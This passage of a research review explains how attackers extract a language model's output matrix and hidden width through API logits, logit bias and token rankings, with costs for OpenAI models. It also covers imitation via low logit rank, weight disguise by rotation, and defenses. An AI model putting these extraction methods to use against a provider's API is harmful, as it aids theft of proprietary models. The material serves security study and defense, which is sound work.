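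Finlayson and colleagues checked both assumptions and found that equal variance held well for most tokens, but real hidden states looked markedly different from Gaussian ones. The proof also has a gap, because the formula applies to the rank of one token's logit across many prompts, but the attack uses the token's position among other tokens within one prompt. With only two tokens, one is always first and the other second, so their positions are perfectly negatively correlated regardless of their logits. The difference probably matters much less with tens of thousands of tokens, and the experiments don't depend on the proof.

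The main experiment used a version of Pythia-70M, which has a width of 512 and a vocabulary of 50,304. Recovery worked fairly well on real text and better on artificial Gaussian hidden states, and it improved with more rankings. As with the six models, Finlayson and colleagues measured the error after freely fitting the recovered matrix to the true W. The recovered matrix was still too coarse to reproduce the model's own rankings, and the trend suggests that near-perfect recovery, if possible at all, would take an exponential number of samples.

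The experiments also tested how many tokens an API could safely rank. A ranking of the top k tokens helps identify a model if a rival model could not produce it from any hidden state. The rival here was a sibling of Pythia-70M, trained on a slightly different version of the same data. At k = 370, half of the 100 rankings tested were impossible for the sibling to produce. The stolen matrix did not match the true W better than the sibling's own matrix did until k reached about 16,000. Between these values, an API would identify its model without exposing W by this standard. For Olmo 3 8B, which has a width of 4,096, the stolen matrix was still a worse match than the comparison model's at k = 4,096. A better attack could lower the upper end of the safe range.

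### Why these experiments cannot test the impossibility proof

The SVD attack has recovered the output projection layer up to a linear transformation on models as wide as 8,192. For recovery up to an orthogonal transformation, the only accuracy figures from a trained model are for a width of 64, and the timings stop at 256. The computational gap lies between these sizes. The ranking attack doesn't narrow the gap, because it targets only the column space, but it shows how little information an attacker needs to recover that space.

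None of these experiments could have shown whether an attack had found the true rotation, because the scoring either fits the rotation and removes it before measuring the error or, in the ellipsoid test of Finlayson and colleagues, leaves it out.

Leaving out the alignment wouldn't help much. The error would be large, but this would show only that one algorithm had picked the wrong rotation, and no number of failed attacks could establish a result about every possible algorithm. Khilar's algorithm did pick the wrong rotation, and the rotation needed to align the two matrices was about as far from no rotation as a random one would be.

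Researchers can test whether a rotated model gives the same outputs, as Sweeney did for reorderings and sign flips. Rounding can still make the logits differ in the last few digits. In principle, those digits carry some information about the rotation, but an attacker would probably need to know the rest of the network to use it.

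## Commercial models: what was extracted, what it is worth, and which defenses work

Carlini and colleagues ran the SVD attack on five OpenAI models that were on sale in January 2024. OpenAI gave permission in advance and checked the results, and the researchers then deleted their data. The API didn't return full logit vectors, so the researchers rebuilt them by using logit bias to pull each token into the list of returned logprobs.

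| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Error in W | Cost of extracting W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | 7 × 10⁻⁴ | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | not attempted | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | not attempted | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | not attempted | $8,000 (estimate) |

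OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. It asked the researchers not to publish the two gpt-3.5-turbo widths, and they left the matrices of the last three models alone to protect the weights. (One sentence in the paper says that the matrix attack worked on all five models, but the notes to its results contradict this.)

Finding the width takes fewer queries than recovering W because the attacker needs only slightly more than h logits per prompt, rather than a logit for every token in the vocabulary. At four logits per query, recovering ada's matrix with 1,024 prompts and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens takes about 13 million queries, which is consistent with the reported figure of under 20 million.

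The researchers measured the errors after fitting an h-by-h matrix to align the extracted weights with the true ones, so these extractions recovered the weights only up to a linear transformation. A test for the type of normalization layer indicated that ada and babbage use LayerNorm. The researchers devised this test after deleting the gpt-3.5-turbo responses, so they could not run it on them.

Finlayson and colleagues (2024) estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo from nearly 6,000 full outputs collected in February 2024. The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because widths are usually powers of two and corrupted outputs would inflate the count. For example, 504 corrupted outputs would make a width of 4,096 look like 4,600.

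The guess that gpt-3.5-turbo's width is 4,096 is plausible but weak, because it assumes the width is a power of two. Babbage-002's width is not, and neither are two of the four LLaMA widths. OpenAI has confirmed to Carlini's team that the width they found was correct, but that number is secret and is for other versions of the model. Finlayson and colleagues also suggested that gpt-3.5-turbo had about 7 billion active parameters, because most known models of width 4,096 do. That inference is even weaker, since a model that uses only some of its weights for each token could be much larger in total.

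### What a copy in the wrong coordinates is worth

Most known uses of a stolen output matrix depend only on its column space, so the linear ambiguity doesn't prevent them. Knowing the column space makes full outputs cheaper to obtain, which helps with attacks that need them, such as reconstructing a hidden prompt or training an imitation of the model. One person can extract the column space and share it with others.

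Customers could also use the column space to check which model an API is serving. Finlayson and colleagues took an output from one training checkpoint of Pythia-70M and found that it lay in that checkpoint's column space but not in those of the checkpoints just before and after. If the outputs change but the column space stays the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only the earlier layers. If the column space changes, the provider has changed W. The method could also expose a company that sells an open model in violation of its license, although slight fine-tuning would evade it.

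An attacker can also use the recovered W to find tokens that the model can never rank first. A token can never rank first when its vector lies inside the convex hull of the other tokens' vectors, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. Multiplying every vector by the same invertible matrix doesn't change whether a vector lies inside the hull, so the attacker's version of W identifies the same tokens as the true one.

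The missing rotation matters only to someone who holds other parts of the model in their original coordinates. This is a deduction from the algebra, and no experiment has tested it. In the toy model, suppose a thief combines the true earlier layers, which produce the hidden state (0.6, 0.8), with the quarter-turned output matrix. The logits are then 0.8, −0.6 and 0.2 instead of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.4, so the first token has the highest logit instead of the third. But a thief with all the earlier layers could compute the hidden states and solve for W exactly, given enough logits from the API. So the rotation is an obstacle only to a thief who has some but not all of the earlier layers.

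An attacker can train new earlier layers to work with the stolen matrix without knowing the rotation, because those layers can learn to produce hidden states in the copy's coordinates. The attacker would still have to train almost the whole model. Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical consequences of learning W and no obvious way to extend the attack to the layer before it.

### Imitation without the true weights

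An imitator may not need W, even up to a symmetry. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) studied a large table of logits with a row for each prompt and a column for each pairing of a possible continuation with a candidate next token. In a wide range of models, this table has approximately low rank. The low rank of W does not explain this, because W constrains only the logits for a single next token.

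If one prompt's row is nearly a weighted sum of other prompts' rows, the same weights work for every continuation in the table. Golowich and colleagues used this to answer a prompt by querying the model only on other prompts, which could be nonsense. They appended the reply so far to each of those prompts, combined the resulting logits using the weights, chose the next token and repeated. On OLMo-1B, this method's token probabilities were closer to the model's own than those of its intermediate training checkpoints were.

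Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) proved in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* that an efficient algorithm can learn any model with this property from its logits. Models whose table has exactly low rank are equivalent to a simple network that keeps a short list of numbers and multiplies it by a matrix that depends on the latest token. Such a network has no layers that match a transformer's. A simplified version of the algorithm, applied to a small story-writing model, produced text such as "there was a big house, where a family lived in the house".

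The proof doesn't yet cover real models. It requires the approximation error to fall as a high power of the rank, but for OLMo2-1B the error fell only as the rank to the power −0.1. At that rate, halving the error requires increasing the rank about 1,000-fold. The algorithm also needs full logits, so restricting access to them would block it as well.

### Rotation as a defense and as a disguise

Rotating its own weights does not protect a provider against query attacks, because the column space of W and the outputs stay the same, so every use described above still works. Regular rotation might help against a thief who steals the weights in pieces, because pieces taken before and after a rotation would not fit together. This is also a deduction, and any overlap between the pieces could let the thief work out the rotation.

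The experiment with Vicuna showed that thieves can disguise stolen weights by rotating them. A test of a model's origin should therefore compare quantities that rotation preserves, such as the column space or the inner products between differences of token vectors.

The activations inside each block also qualify, since the rotation cancels before it reaches them. The test that detected the disguised Vicuna relies on such activations. Zhu and colleagues first match the hidden units of the two models, which undoes any reordering, and then measure how similar the matched units are. For 141 pairs of independently trained models, the p-values were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be for unrelated models. For related pairs they were close to 0, even after the researchers had retrained whole layers from scratch.

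An API can also help verify allegedly leaked weights. In their 2026 ranking study, Finlayson and colleagues propose collecting a few token rankings from the API and testing whether the leaked output matrix could produce them. A rotated copy would pass, because the test checks only whether some hidden state gives the ranking, but a modified copy would fail. In their experiment, after one training step that changed no weight by more than 0.000122, the matrix could no longer produce any of the full rankings they tested.

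### What each defense hides

If a provider removes logit bias from its API, callers see logprobs only for the tokens the model ranks highest. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs from such an API. But customers can then no longer use logit bias to ban words or control the form of a reply.

The remaining logprobs can still leak information about the input. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models whether an image contained a certain object. Simple classifiers using the top logits for the one-word answer could often identify details the question had not mentioned, such as the object's size or material.

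OpenAI chose a milder option and stopped logit bias from affecting logprobs. In principle, an attacker can still recover a token's logit by raising its bias until the model outputs that token, because the bias required reveals the logit. But the best method that Carlini and colleagues found for this kind of API needs 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 for the original attack, and is slightly less precise. For a model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the total rises from about 100 million queries to 1.5 billion. They also calculated that, if logits are independent and evenly distributed, any attack would need at least about half as many queries as theirs. However, an attacker who already knows the column space from an earlier extraction can still get new full outputs with relatively few queries.

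Carlini and colleagues also suggested replacing logit bias with a block-list, which would let customers ban tokens but not adjust their scores. This would stop their attack, but according to the 2026 ranking study, a caller could still find the order of the tokens by banning them one by one. With full rankings for many thousands of prompts, an attacker could approximately recover the column space.

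Limiting the length of the block-list should prevent this attack. OpenAI's logit bias used to accept at most 300 tokens, and a block-list of that length would reveal only the top 301 tokens, below the roughly 16,000 at which the ranking attack began to expose Pythia-70M's matrix. That threshold comes from one attack on one small model, but the margin is large. Even without a limit, ranking 100,000 tokens takes about 100,000 queries per prompt.

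Rate limits could keep an attacker below the h logits per prompt that the attack needs. To conceal any width up to 8,192, an API that returns five logprobs at a time would have to cap logit-bias queries at about 1,600 per prompt. The provider would have to store every customer's queries and pool them across accounts, since an attacker could open many. This creates a privacy problem. Detecting suspicious queries has worked poorly against similar attacks.

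In preliminary tests, Carlini and colleagues added random noise to the logits of GPT-2, ada and babbage. The same prompt always received the same noise, so an attacker could not average it away by repeating a query. More noise made the recovered matrix less accurate, but it would also make the logprobs less useful to honest customers. An attacker could probably offset moderate noise by sending more prompts, because the SVD combines information from all of them.

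Quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits, is a weaker form of noise. It did not hide LLaMA 7B's width because rounding the entries of W doesn't change its number of columns, so the logits still lie in a space of at most h dimensions.

A provider can also make a model look wider than it is. Carlini and colleagues added columns to GPT-2 Small's output matrix, at right angles to the real ones, and used random numbers as their inputs. The attack then gave a width of 1,024 instead of 768. The extra columns must be small enough not to affect the model's predictions but large enough to look real.

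This hides the width, but the recovered space still contains the true column space. If the random numbers change with every query, two responses to the same prompt would differ only along the false directions, and an attacker could use the differences to identify and remove those directions. To prevent this, the provider would need to use the same random numbers each time a prompt is repeated.

The most thorough defense replaces W with two matrices and a nonlinear step between them, so that the logits no longer lie in an h-dimensional space. The intermediate layer has to be wider than the vocabulary, or the attacker will find that layer's width instead of h. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the second matrix would need more than 10 billion weights, compared with 410 million for an ordinary W of width 4,096.

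Finlayson and colleagues suggest a cheaper design in which the model handles text as bytes instead of tokens. There are only 256 possible bytes, far fewer than the hidden dimension of a large model, so the logits can fill their whole space and reveal nothing about the hidden dimension. The provider would have to train a new model to use this design.

### What providers expose in late 2026

OpenAI's API reference, whose examples use GPT-6.2 Astra, still lists logit bias and logprobs but says that newer reasoning models may not support every option. Google changed its API in response to the attack, though Carlini and colleagues don't say how, and it still offered logprobs for Gemini models in 2025. Anthropic's API ignores logit bias and logprobs in requests written in OpenAI's format.

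Researchers differ on how widely commercial APIs offer logprobs. In their paper on ellipsoid signatures, Finlayson and colleagues called OpenAI the only major commercial provider that offered them, but Google did too. In October 2026, Fedzechkina and colleagues wrote that many leading APIs expose the top 20 logits. The documentation suggests that the APIs still include the option, but that OpenAI, at least, no longer offers it for its newest models.

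### The ellipsoid as a secret key

Because a model's ellipsoid is so expensive to find, Finlayson and colleagues propose using it as a secret key to prove where an output came from. The provider would give the key to a trusted third party, which would check an output by mapping its logprobs back to a normalized hidden state and checking whether that state has the right length. If a user sued over a harmful reply and the provider denied having produced it, the third party could settle the question.

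They tested the check on four open models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 8B. They first adjusted each model's outputs to fit the other models' column spaces, so that the column space alone could not identify the source. The true source still had the smallest error by several orders of magnitude.

The key is the information needed to narrow the ambiguity from a linear map to an orthogonal one. The third party doesn't need the rotation, and a forger who has only run the SVD attack lacks the key. The scheme therefore depends on ellipsoid fitting taking much more computation than the SVD attack, and a much faster way to fit ellipsoids would break it. With known methods, the computation needed for forgery grows only as a power of the model's width, whereas cryptographers normally want it to grow exponentially.

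The scheme has practical limits too. Any change to W or the final normalization layer changes the key. A forger can save genuine outputs and arrange them into a conversation that never took place, because each output passes the check separately. Finlayson and colleagues suggest keeping a database of every output, which would be expensive, or checking whether each output fits the text before it. The third party also needs more than h logprobs for a single token, and current APIs return at most 20. Anyone who holds the key can forge outputs, so the third party must be trustworthy.

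Token rankings might offer stronger protection. Finlayson and colleagues proved in 2026 that finding an output matrix that can produce a given set of rankings is NP-hard. They also tried to forge a random 128-by-64 matrix. Attempts to fit more than 50 rankings usually failed. With 48 rankings, three of five attempts succeeded, but none of the three forged matrices could produce any of the 2,000 other rankings tested. The proof covers only the hardest cases of forging a matrix, so typical cases could be easier. It is also unknown whether someone could forge a single convincing ranking without finding the matrix.
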